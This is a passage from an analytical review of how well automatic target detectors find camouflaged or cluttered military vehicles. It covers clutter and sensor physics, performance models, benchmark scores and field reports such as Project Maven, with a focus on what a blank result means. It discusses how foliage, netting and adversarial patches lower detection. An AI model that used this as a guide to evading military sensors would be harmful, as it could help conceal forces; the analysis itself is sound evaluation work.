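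Finally, a target may be large, sharp and uncovered and still score badly because it looks unlike the training images. The software converts each candidate into a set of measurements and learns in training which combinations count as a target. An unfamiliar vehicle's measurements can fall outside those combinations. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, notes that the same vehicle looks different by day and night, in different seasons, while moving or firing, and after rain, and that no training set can sample every condition. The striped trucks reported from Ukraine (see the section on field trials) may combine a broken outline with an unfamiliar appearance. A person looking at the image might recognise such a vehicle at once, but could seldom do so with one that has lost its contrast.

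### Background that competes with the target

Clutter can cause a miss without changing the target's score. A vehicle that ranks third among the candidates in open desert may rank fortieth beside a scrapyard, and a system that forwards only the top twenty will drop it. More often, clutter causes misses by forcing a higher detection threshold. *Target Detection by Marine Radar*, a textbook, explains that a radar can keep its chosen false alarm probability in clutter only by raising the threshold, which reduces the probability of detection. Rain has this effect at sea because its echoes add to the receiver's noise.

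*Analysis of high-resolution land clutter*, a study of a fixed radar at Malvern in England, found that small areas with unusual echoes caused most of the false alarms. A single threshold high enough to suppress those false alarms also misses targets in areas with little clutter. The study tested a threshold that varied with the local echoes, and it outperformed two standard methods. With such a threshold, however, the probability of detection varies across the image, so the absence of a detection can be stronger evidence that no target is present in one area than in the area next to it.

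How much clutter a scene contains also depends on the target. Ratches and colleagues give the example of infrared images of the American desert, where a system looking for people faces a lot of clutter because cacti resemble people, but a system looking for vehicles faces very little. A flight that finds neither is therefore much better evidence that there are no vehicles than that there are no people.

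The usual way to put a number on clutter comes from Schmieder and Weathersby (1983), in *Detection Performance in Clutter with Variable Resolution*. They divided a scene into cells about the size of the target, calculated the standard deviation of brightness within each, and averaged the results over the scene. The signal-to-clutter ratio compares the target's contrast with this figure:

SCR = |target brightness − background brightness| / clutter

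Observers then searched for military targets on a television monitor with no time limit. For a high probability of detection, they needed nearly six line pairs across the target at the lowest ratios, but fewer than 0.25 at the highest. If only resolution changes with distance, the same camera may therefore have to be more than twenty times closer to a target at the lowest ratios than at the highest.

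Later experiments support the measure for human observers. In *Target acquisition and false alarms in clutter*, Grossman, Hadar and colleagues (1995) found that experienced observers' detections correlated strongly with the ratio. Doll and Schmieder (1993), in *Observer false alarm effects on detection in clutter*, add that the resolution an observer needs in moderate or heavy clutter depends on the false alarm probability. Some apparent gains in sensitivity may therefore only reflect observers being more willing to guess.

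The ratio's main weakness is that it measures how much brightness varies, not how closely the background resembles the target. A field of pale stones may vary more than a yard with three wrecked tanks, but the wrecks would probably be easier to confuse with a real tank. A busy-looking background also doesn't always make a target harder to find. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, describe a 1970 experiment in which the share of observers who found a vehicle was roughly 20% higher in foliage than on sand. They connect such differences to contrast as well as clutter.

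### Visible light, heat and radar compared

The same vehicle can be obvious to one sensor and absent from the image of another, because each measures a different physical quantity.

| Sensor | What it measures | What makes a vehicle stand out | Effect of cover | Effect of weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light | Colour, brightness, texture, shadow | Leaves, netting and roofs block the view | Darkness, cloud, fog and haze weaken or block the image |
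| Thermal camera | Emitted infrared radiation | Temperature differences | The image shows the temperature of the cover, not of the vehicle beneath it | Works in darkness; cloud and fog weaken it, and rain or the time of day can even out temperatures |
| Synthetic-aperture radar | Microwave echoes | Strong echoes from metal surfaces and corners | Leaves scatter short wavelengths; longer ones penetrate better but usually give coarser images; metal blocks both | Works in darkness and through cloud; heavy rain can weaken the signal and add echoes |

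The thermal contrast between a parked vehicle and the ground changes during the day because they warm and cool at different speeds. When their temperatures cross, the vehicle nearly disappears from a thermal image. A radar image does not depend on temperature, but the strength of a vehicle's echo changes with the radar's viewing angle.

Multispectral and hyperspectral cameras, which are less common sensors, record many narrow bands of wavelength and can separate paint or fabric from real vegetation of the same colour. Laser radar, also less common, measures the distance to each point and so recovers an object's shape. In 2011, Ratches described the spectral systems as large, expensive and limited to daylight, and laser radar as unsuited to searching.

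Even when sensors miss different targets, whether combining them reduces misses depends on the rule the system uses to combine their results. Suppose that one sensor detects 80% of vehicles and another 60%, that each raises a false alarm in 5% of empty squares, and that their errors are independent. A system that reports a target when either sensor does will detect 92% of vehicles and raise false alarms in 9.75% of empty squares. If it requires both to agree, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but detection falls to 48%, which is worse than either sensor alone. If the second sensor misses every vehicle that the first one misses, the "either" rule detects only 80%, and the second sensor adds only false alarms. This can happen with a visible-light and a thermal camera above dense trees, because leaves block both. To interpret a blank result from several sensors, operators need to know which rule the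 system applies.

The Army's early trials of combined sensors mostly reduced false alarms. Ratches and colleagues describe flights over desert in which adding laser or millimetre-wave radar data to thermal images cut the false alarm rate almost tenfold. In a test over farmland and woods, combining thermal and radar data improved detection only somewhat but again cut false alarms sharply. Fewer false alarms can still reduce misses indirectly, because operators can then lower the detection threshold.

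### From Johnson's criteria to the targeting task performance metric

John Johnson's criteria were the first widely used way to predict whether a person would find a target in an image. In the 1950s, he had observers look through image intensifiers at scale models of vehicles and at charts of dark and light bars. He found the finest bars the observers could make out and counted how many line pairs of that width would fit across the vehicle.

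Sjaardema and colleagues give the same figures for detection (1 line pair) and recognition (4) as the rule of thumb that Ratches and colleagues quote. For identification they give 6.4 instead of 8, and they also give 1.4 for telling which way the object faces. All of Johnson's figures are for a 50% chance of success, so half of the attempts to detect a target will still miss it if the image just meets the detection criterion. Johnson's original work also did not account for clutter.

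In 1974, Johnson and his colleague Lawson published a formula for other probabilities. If N is the number of line pairs across the target and N₅₀ the number needed for a 50% chance, then

P = (N/N₅₀)^E / [1 + (N/N₅₀)^E], where E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

This is the probability with unlimited viewing time. Doubling the resolution from N₅₀ raises it from 50% to 94%, and halving the resolution lowers it to 11%.

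Later versions built contrast and clutter into N₅₀. A US Army model from 2005 uses

N₅₀ = 0.75 C [(C/ΔT)² + 1]

where C is 1 for low clutter, 2 for medium and 2.7 for high, and ΔT is the target's thermal contrast in degrees. ΔT includes temperature differences within the target, so a vehicle with the same average temperature as the ground can still have contrast if its engine is hot. The next table combines the two formulas for a vehicle with four line pairs across it.

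| Thermal contrast | Low clutter | Medium clutter | High clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | over 99% | 92% | 58% |
| 1 degree | 99% | 13% | 2% |

Losing two degrees of contrast makes almost no difference in low clutter, but in medium clutter it would cause nearly everyone to miss a target that they would otherwise have found. Camouflage and clutter together therefore reduce detection far more than their separate effects would suggest. The exact percentages are less certain because people assign the clutter levels by judgment.

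Johnson's method has a deeper flaw. It rates an imager by the finest detail it can show at the target's contrast, and two imagers with the same limit may differ greatly in how clearly they show everything coarser. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs designed the targeting task performance (TTP) metric to count the whole range:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

Here C is the target's contrast, ξ is the fineness of detail in cycles (line pairs) per milliradian of viewing angle, and CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast that an observer using the imager can see at that fineness. The integral covers every ξ at which C is greater than CTF(ξ).

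Suppose two imagers both lose the target at 5 cycles per milliradian, but below that point the target's contrast is 4 times the visible minimum on one and 16 times on the other. Johnson's method rates them equally, while their TTP values are 10 and 20. Predicted range is proportional to the TTP metric, so the clearer imager should work at about twice the distance if contrast does not fade on the way. The TTP metric also covers digital sharpening and the effects of dividing an image into pixels, which Johnson's method handles badly. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004), in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, equate one Johnson cycle with 2.7 TTP cycles for recognition and identification.

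*Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) explains that all these models predict how well a group of human observers performs with a given imager. They do not give the miss rate of a neural network. They are more useful for deciding whether to have someone re-examine an image in which no target was found. If the model gives a person a 13% chance of finding the vehicle, a second negative result from that person adds little evidence that the vehicle is absent.

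### What the Army's reviews concluded

By 1997, Army laboratories had tested more than 75 versions of ATR software. Ratches and colleagues reviewed that work and found real but limited progress. The early systems detected at most 70% of targets in low clutter, and their recognition was little better than guessing. Later systems, which compared candidates with stored templates, detected about 80% in low to medium clutter, but with many false alarms. Clutter reduced the highest achievable detection rate of one modern template-matching algorithm by up to 40%. Ratches and colleagues judged the technology useful in some scenes with low to medium clutter and few possible target types.

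Fourteen years later, Ratches reached a similar conclusion. Aided recognition was useful in low clutter, but medium and heavy clutter produced an unacceptable number of false alarms, sometimes enough for operators to switch the system off. Camouflage and variation in how targets looked also reduced performance. Airborne systems did somewhat better than ground systems, because clutter seen from above interferes less with detecting vehicles and a known altitude makes it easier to estimate how large a target should appear.

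The 2011 review predates the neural detectors in use today, so neither set of results indicates current detection rates. Ratches also writes that he could not give precise performance data in an unclassified paper, so outsiders cannot check some of his conclusions. His warning that each ROC curve holds only for the conditions of its test, including the training images, is less dated. Simulated scenes did not solve this problem. In earlier tests, they gave detection rates close to those from real images but quite different false alarm rates, probably because the artificial backgrounds contained different confusing objects.

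### Predicting misses from the image itself

If performance depends so much on the scene, a detection rate estimated for the particular image would be a better input for Bayes' rule than a single rate from a brochure. Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007) tried to produce such an estimate for an Army directorate in *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*.

They took 80 infrared images from flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and ran two detectors on them. GENIE Pro learned from pixels that a person had marked as target or background, and eCognition followed rules that an expert had written. For each image, they recorded the share of targets detected and the number of false alarms. They also calculated several properties of the image:

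- how far small regions differed from their surroundings
- the amount of clutter and the density of edges
- the number of pixels on the target and its contrast with the expected background
- the similarity between the target and patches of clutter

They then used stepwise regression, a statistical method that adds properties to a formula one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. The first formula for GENIE Pro's detection rate explained 54% of the variation between images (an R² of 0.54). Ralph and colleagues next added the difference between each image's properties and the average for the training images, and R² rose to 0.80. The best formula was

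detection rate = 0.822 − 0.018 D + 0.0001 P + 0.816 S

where D is the difference in clutter from the training images, P the average number of pixels on the target, and S the average similarity between target and clutter. An increase of 10 in D lowers the predicted detection rate by 18 percentage points. With a 50% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, a fall from 80% to 62% would raise the probability of a target after a blank result from 17% to 29%.

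The same approach worked poorly for eCognition, with an R² of 0.23 for detection. The two detectors had similar overall rates but failed on different images, and Ralph and colleagues concluded that a single formula was unlikely to work for all detectors. An operator could not apply a forecast for one product to another.

Even the 0.80 needs caution, because it measures how well the formula fits the images used to build it, and Ralph and colleagues report no test on new ones. Some coefficients also have unexpected signs. GENIE Pro's predicted detection rate rises when clutter looks more like the target, and eCognition's falls when the target has more contrast. Many of the image properties vary together, which can produce such reversals in a regression, so the formulas may describe these 80 images better than detection in general.

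Ralph and colleagues wanted a forecast for places where nobody knows what is present, but P and S can be measured only if the target's size and position are known. With a blank image, an operator would have to assume a target, such as a truck of 200 pixels at the edge of a wood, and ask how often the detector would find it. The answer is the detection probability needed for Bayes' rule, but it holds only for the assumed truck, and a smaller or better camouflaged one would need its own forecast.

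Geilhufe (2019) describes similar work on sonar at the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, where researchers use the sonar image quality and seabed complexity measured during a mission to estimate how well an underwater vehicle is searching for mines. With these estimates, a search team could send the vehicle back over areas where finding no mines is only weak evidence that there are none.

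A low forecast of detector performance is more informative than a high one. If the forecast is low, the detector would probably have missed even an ordinary target in this image, so a blank result should hardly change the prior probability that a target is present. If the forecast is high, the detector would probably have found a target like those in the test images. The forecast does not cover a vehicle under a roof, because hiding a vehicle this way changes none of the measured properties of the image.

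## Tests of detectors on camouflaged and cluttered images

The detection probability in Bayes' rule has to come from a test. Many published tests of neural detectors use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images in which people have marked the objects. Camouflage and unfamiliar surroundings can greatly lower a detector's score on these tests, but few of the scores can be used directly as a probability of detection.

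### Vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral covers

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how a detector trained on uncamouflaged military vehicles performs on camouflaged ones. They took a general detector pretrained on several large image collections and trained it further on 360 photographs, 24 of each of 15 vehicle types. For seven of the types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks, they collected 303 test photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multispectral camouflage, a covering meant to work against several kinds of sensor. For comparison, they used 190 pictures of the same seven types without camouflage.

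They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), the most common score for neural detectors. To calculate it, a tester sorts all the boxes the detector proposes for one class by their confidence scores, highest first. A box is correct if it has the right class and sufficiently overlaps the box marked around an object. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At each point in the list, the tester calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all objects of that class found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

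Suppose that there are four tanks and that the detector's first, third and fourth boxes are correct, its second is wrong, and it never finds the last tank. The precision is 1 at the first find, 0.67 at the second and 0.75 at the third. Averaging these with a zero for the missed tank gives 0.60, or 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. (Standard software smooths the curve first, which raises the figure to 63.)

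Stein and colleagues used a strict version that averages the results for ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A detector that found and correctly named every vehicle would score only 50 if each of its boxes had an IoU of 0.72, because they would pass five of the ten thresholds.

The table gives mAP for five ways of training the detector, each averaged over three runs.

| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
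|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% with synthetic camouflage (Flux) | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% with synthetic camouflage (Qwen) | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 50% with synthetic camouflage (Qwen, adapted to real examples) | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Camouflage lowered the original detector's score by about 30 points. Foliage and netting lowered it most, which Stein and colleagues attribute to how these break up a vehicle's outline. The score was only about 11 points lower with multispectral camouflage, but those pictures cover four vehicle types and the uncamouflaged score covers seven, so some of the difference may come from the vehicles instead of the camouflage.

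The other rows show attempts to recover the loss without training the detector on real camouflaged vehicles. The researchers used text prompts to have two image-editing models, Flux and Qwen, add camouflage to the training photographs. Qwen worked better, raising the score on camouflaged vehicles by 13 points. Black bars drawn across the photographs raised it by 6 even though they look nothing like camouflage, so part of the gain probably came from training on partly covered vehicles of any kind.

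Training against one kind of cover did not always help with another. Neither model could produce convincing multispectral camouflage from a written description, and the score for that type was lower after training on their pictures than before. Adapting Qwen with 14 examples based on real multispectral camouflage raised the score to 79.8, but left the foliage score 11 points lower than with the unadapted model. An overall score for "camouflaged vehicles" can therefore misrepresent performance against any one kind of cover. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was as high as 6 points.

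Even the best detector overall scored about 18 points lower on camouflaged vehicles than on uncamouflaged ones. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and Stein and colleagues say the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling the types apart, because six of the seven have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. If the detector labels a Leopard 2 under branches as an M1A2, that counts as a miss even though an operator would still see a mark, so the lower score does not mean that the detector failed to notice 18% more vehicles.

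The test therefore provides little evidence of how often camouflage leaves a screen with no detections. This may have happened rarely in these close-ups and could happen much more often in drone images where the vehicle is only 12 pixels long, but the study did not test such images. It also tested only one detector, and the researchers chose each final version by its score on uncamouflaged pictures, which they acknowledge was not the best way to select one for camouflaged vehicles.

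Even if every error had been a failure to find a vehicle, mAP would not give the miss rate, because it summarises performance over all score thresholds and an operator uses only one. Suppose ten tanks appear in a set of images. Detector A finds six with no false alarms but misses the other four at every threshold. Detector B finds all ten at its lowest threshold, but about four in ten of its boxes are false alarms at every threshold. Both have an average precision of about 0.6, although A's miss rate is never below 40% and B's can fall to zero. It would therefore be a mistake to use 0.568 in Bayes' rule as the probability of detecting a camouflaged vehicle.

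### Drone and radar images

Some tests on overhead images use adversarial patches, which are patterns that a computer has optimised to confuse a detector. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, added 24 such patterns digitally to buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. He measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

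F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's mean F1 score was 0.55 on the original images and 0.38 with the patterns added. Scores for single patterns ranged from 0.25 to 0.49.

Van Etten then trained a second detector to look for the patterns instead of the vehicles. Its mean F1 score was 0.68, so the patterns were on average easier to detect than the vehicles had been without patterns. It largely failed to detect two of the 24 patterns, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. He suggests this was because they looked very different from the patterns used to train it.

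These results are four years old and come from patterns pasted into image files. Nobody printed the patterns and photographed them from the air, where light, dirt and viewing angle would change how they look. The original detector was also weak, with an F1 score of only 0.43 for trucks without a pattern. F1 has a similar problem to mAP, because a score of 0.38 could mean 90% precision and 24% recall, or 38% for both.

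The idea of a second detector is still useful for interpreting a negative result. If a vehicle detector detects nothing, searching the same image for nets, covers or unusual patterns can add evidence because the search targets different features.

Data for testing detectors on military scenes are limited. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, point out that KIIT-MiTA, a collection of drone images of military scenes, does not account for the variety of real-world conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses STORE, a more varied collection of 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway, partly in snow. The study merges labels such as "car", "bus" and "truck" into "vehicle",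 so a detector that calls an armoured vehicle a truck can still get credit for finding it. Recall measured this way is closer to what an operator needs than a score that penalises confusion between tank types. The STORE images are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Radar researchers have measured the effect of changed conditions in more detail. Over half of their studies still use MSTAR, a 1990s collection that shows ten types of military vehicle on grass. Modern software correctly identifies nearly 99% of the vehicles in its standard test. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) produced a much larger and harder collection. They placed 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings and made more than 194,000 images of them with a radar on a drone.

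One study tested six detectors under matched conditions, where the training and test images were of the same kind, and under "extended operating conditions", where they differed in one respect. It scored the detectors by mAP at a single IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Difference between training and test images | Best score among the six detectors |
|---|---|
| None | 95.5 |
| Radar frequency band | 87.5 |
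| Polarization (the orientation of the radar waves) | 75.3 |
| Scene: trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 37.2 |
| Height of view: trained at 15 degrees above the horizon, tested at 30, 45 and 60 | 33.5 |
| Direction of view: trained on one sixth of the circle around the vehicle, tested on the rest | 28.7 |

The detectors performed fairly well on a different radar band but badly on a new scene or viewing angle. The best score was 32.8 in woodland and 9.9 at the steepest viewing angle. The detector that had scored highest under matched conditions, with 95.5, came last of the six when the scene changed, with 20.4.

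The extended tests also used fewer training images, between about 19,000 and 28,000 instead of 68,000, which could explain some of the fall. The smaller training sets are unlikely to explain most of it, because the best score in the test with a changed radar band was still 87.5 with only about 28,000 training images.

As in the TNO test, the scores count both missed vehicles and wrongly typed vehicles as errors. A separate test, in which classifiers only had to name the type of vehicle in an image, suggests that wrong types were a large part of the problem. After training on open-ground images, the best of ten classifiers was right for 27.6% of the woodland images, and seven were right for less than 7%. Liu and colleagues observe that the detectors were better than the classifiers at separating vehicles from background clutter in woodland. The detectors therefore probably missed a much smaller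 share of the vehicles than the low scores suggest, but the scores do not show how small that share was.

On the other hand, the vehicles were easier to find in this test than they would be in a real search. Each image is a small square cut around a known vehicle, so the detectors never had to search a whole wood. The vehicles also stood apart from one another, so the test did not cover crowded places such as car parks. The annotators could not label some of the most heavily hidden vehicles, so the test also excluded cases in which a detector would be especially likely to report nothing.

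### Benchmarks for camouflaged object detection

Camouflaged object detection is a separate field of computer vision that often uses pictures of animals. The software gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a hidden object. Testers compare these values with an outline a person has drawn.

Many of these benchmarks use ordinary colour photographs, but *MCOD* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses images recorded in eight wavelength bands, in places such as parks, grassy fields and paved roads. The team collected over 4,200 images and kept 1,527, rejecting blurred or misaligned ones and those in which the object was poorly camouflaged. The hidden objects cover 0.429% of the image on average.

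The researchers tested eleven methods and scored them partly by the F-measure, which combines precision and recall for pixels. The best method scored 0.698, and the median was 0.444. For four of the methods, they also compared the eight bands with ordinary colour. The extra bands raised the F-measure for all four, from 0.553 to 0.654 for one and from 0.149 to 0.386 for another. This fits the physics in the previous section. The researchers deliberately selected well-camouflaged objects, so the scores do not show how a detector would perform on a typical mix of targets.

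Another common score, the mean absolute error, can look good even when the software finds nothing. It is the average difference between the software's value for a pixel and the correct value, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. In the MCOD images, the correct value is 0 for more than 99.5% of pixels, so a program that marked nothing would have an error of about 0.004. Two of the eleven methods did better, four scored the same and five did worse.

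Video could help reveal a camouflaged target because movement can give it away. In *CAMotion*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 474 videos of 151 animal species and tested 18 methods on them. The areas marked by the best method had an average IoU of 0.551 with the animals' true outlines. Small animals, unclear edges, partial cover and several animals in one frame caused the most difficulty.

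Surprisingly, the best method treated each frame as a separate picture. It was good at telling animals from their background, but it sometimes lost an animal it had found in earlier frames. The best method designed for video followed animals more steadily but could mistake background for an animal and carry the mistake into later frames. These persistent errors are another reason not to count video frames as independent looks.

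Yao and colleagues also tested SAM2, a general model that usually needs the object marked in the first frame. Without that mark, it found almost nothing (average IoU 0.003). These results may not apply to parked vehicles, because 93.4% of the animals moved or changed shape during the video, which gave the software a clue it would not get from a parked vehicle.

Detectors can also look for hidden objects by zooming in. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where Camouflage Breaks*, built a system that makes a first map of the whole picture at reduced size, then examines up to three parts of the picture at higher resolution. Zooming raised the F-measure from 0.705 to 0.817 on pictures whose objects each covered less than 5% of the image, but by only 0.015 for large objects.

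The system uses its first map to decide where to zoom, so it may never take a closer look at an object that is missing from that map. A person who reviews only the alerts has a similar problem. In one of the published failures, the system mostly marked a nearby striped object and missed the real target. An operator who correctly dismissed that mark might conclude that the place was empty. Zooming in also made the map less accurate about 25% of the time.

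Zhang and colleagues use a version of the F-measure that gives more weight to precision than to recall:

F = 1.3 × precision × recall / (0.3 × precision + recall)

F is 0.81 when precision is 90% and recall is 60%, but it falls to 0.65 when precision is 60% and recall is 90%, even though the software then finds far more of the object. A method can therefore score higher while missing more, so F can rank methods in the wrong order for someone who wants to rely on a negative result.

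Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Context-measure*, also criticise the usual scores for giving equal credit for marking obvious and well-hidden parts of an animal. In one example, people ranked three outputs for a picture of an octopus by how well they captured a shadowed tentacle, and none of three widely used scores gave the same order. Wang and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to pixels whose colour blends into the surroundings. In their own test on 750 outputs, it agreed better with human rankings. But it still measures how well the software outlines an object that the tester knows is there.

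### Test sets without empty scenes

Measuring how often a detector correctly reports nothing requires images with no target, which most of the test sets in this section lack.

| Test | Test material | Empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Radar images cut around known vehicles | None |
| Li and colleagues | 500 eight-band images | None |
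| Yao and colleagues | 115 videos | None by design; they kept only clips with a camouflaged animal |
| Van Etten | 1,610 drone images of mostly busy places | Possibly some, but the F1 score does not count correct blanks |

At least one well-known collection, COD10K, includes empty scenes, with about 3,000 of its 10,000 pictures showing only background. In their experiments, however, Yao and colleagues used only the 5,066 pictures with camouflaged objects. One likely reason is that the usual scores do not work on an empty picture. Recall, for example, is the share of the object that the software found, so with no object it is zero divided by zero.

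A test that leaves out empty scenes also allows methods that would be useless for declaring a place clear. For a test on pictures with several hidden objects, Zhang and colleagues rescaled each map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, then marked every pixel above 0.5. Unless the map is uniform, this marks something in every picture, including one of bare ground. They also tested their system on finding industrial defects, but only in photographs that contained one.

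Suppose a detector marks something in 95% of the images that contain a vehicle. If it also marks something in 5% of empty images, a blank result lowers the probability of a vehicle from 50% to 5%. If it marks something in 90% of empty images, a blank result lowers the probability only to 33%. On a test set without empty scenes, the detector would get the same score in both cases. A small false alarm rate hardly affects the posterior, as an earlier section explained, but such a test set cannot show that the rate is small.

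A more useful test would use photographs of the same places with and without vehicles, set the detector to the threshold that operators use, and count how many images of each kind it leaves blank. It would also need enough images to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a detector left 20 of the 93 foliage pictures in the TNO test blank (an invented result), its measured miss rate would be 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 31%. With a 50% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, the probability that a vehicle is present after a blank result could be anywhere from 13% to 25%. The pictures might also not resemble the place being searched, which would add to the uncertainty.

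Some researchers now treat "nothing there" as a possible answer. *CFCamo* (2026) presents camouflaged object detection as a choice between detecting an object and abstaining. General vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, could also say whether a target is present, but evidence suggests they have trouble with camouflage. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on artificial pictures like the dotted plates used to check for colour blindness, with tasks including recognising and counting the hidden shapes. People did far better than the models, especially when the colours were similar. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and finding a shape among coloured dots is a different task from finding a vehicle under a net.

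## Field trials and reports from systems in use

A field trial can measure misses because its organisers know where they put the vehicles. In combat, an army doesn't know where all the targets are, so it can count the ones its software found but seldom the ones it missed. Most public figures on detectors in military use come from combat or from officials' remarks about unpublished tests. These figures reflect real conditions better than benchmark results do, but few can be used as the detection probability in Bayes' rule.

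### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project later added satellite images and other data. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, which shows possible targets on a map and was built largely by Palantir.

The earliest public accuracy figure is about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in December 2017. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, attributes the figure to the news site Defense One and does not explain who measured it or how.

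*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes a much weaker start. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after they began using it again, more than half of its detections were wrong. This does not necessarily contradict the 80% figure. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 200 objects, 80 of which are vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong. The two figures may also describe different places, since Trajectory Magazine puts the first deployment in the Middle East.

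Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that troops disliked the software partly because its marks flickered on and off, since it judged each frame of video separately. Someone who sees no mark at a given moment may therefore be looking between two detections of the same vehicle. Manson also describes the software's first success, when it marked a person hiding in bushes during a live operation before any human had noticed them. This shows that a detector can sometimes find a concealed target that people miss, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody has reported how many other people hid in bushes without being marked.

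The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. The summary does not define "identified", give the number of objects, or mention whether any were concealed.

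How much a blank result lowers the probability that a target is present depends on the missing definition. If 60% and 84% are probabilities of detection, and both false alarm rates are assumed to be 5%, a blank result would lower a prior probability of 50% to 30% for Maven and 14% for the analysts. But if the test required naming the objects, some of Maven's errors were probably wrong labels rather than missed objects. In that case 30% would be too high for an ordinary vehicle, though it could still be far too low for one under a net.

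Maven's performance has also changed with its surroundings and its training. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The project gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians by May, and according to Kraus, it passed 267 on its busiest day. Retraining helped the software find more, but a column of tanks on a road is an easy target, and success with it is weak evidence that the software would find tanks scattered through a wood.

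Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the corps developed the system. Soldiers told her team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. The corps tests and revises the software every 90 days, alongside exercises that can end with units firing at practice targets. These exercises could produce a real miss rate, since the organisers know where the targets are, but Probasco gives none and considers it inappropriate to publish the details of a system still in operation.

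A general of the corps gave the system a "C" in 2024, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. He also described a check the corps runs every 90 days, in which people stand over the analysts as the software labels something a tank. As he described it, the check starts with an alert from the software, so it cannot reveal targets the software missed.

Officials have been more open about speed. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven. The official told her that computer vision raised the number of targets US forces could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models have since raised it to five thousand. These figures don't measure how many targets the system missed. A system that finds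 a thousand targets may have found nearly all of them or only a tenth.

Manson's accounts of more recent work are mostly descriptive. In 2025 the developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that algorithms meant for drones could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers. But spray on a small drone boat's lens could interrupt tracking, and Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones she investigated. Outsiders have little chance of obtaining better figures because, as Kraus notes, the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is classified.

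### An Air Force test with a different sensor

In December 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a test in which an experimental target detector failed badly without any camouflage, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The developers first gave the software data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

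The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which caused the drop in performance. The angle alone could explain much of it. In the ATRNet-STAR radar tests, changing the viewing height was enough to lower the best score drastically.

Simpson did not explain whether the 25% was the share of missiles found, the share of labels that were correct, or something else. If it was the detection probability and the false alarm rate was 5%, a blank result would lower the probability that a missile is present only from 50% to 44%. An operator who mistook the software's 90% confidence for its detection probability would calculate 10% instead. The operator also can't look up how doubtful a particular miss was, because the display shows confidence scores only for objects that the software reports.

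Raising the threshold is the usual remedy for false alarms, but it works only if false alarms score lower than correct detections. A detector that gives false alarms high scores could still produce many of them at the higher threshold while missing real targets.

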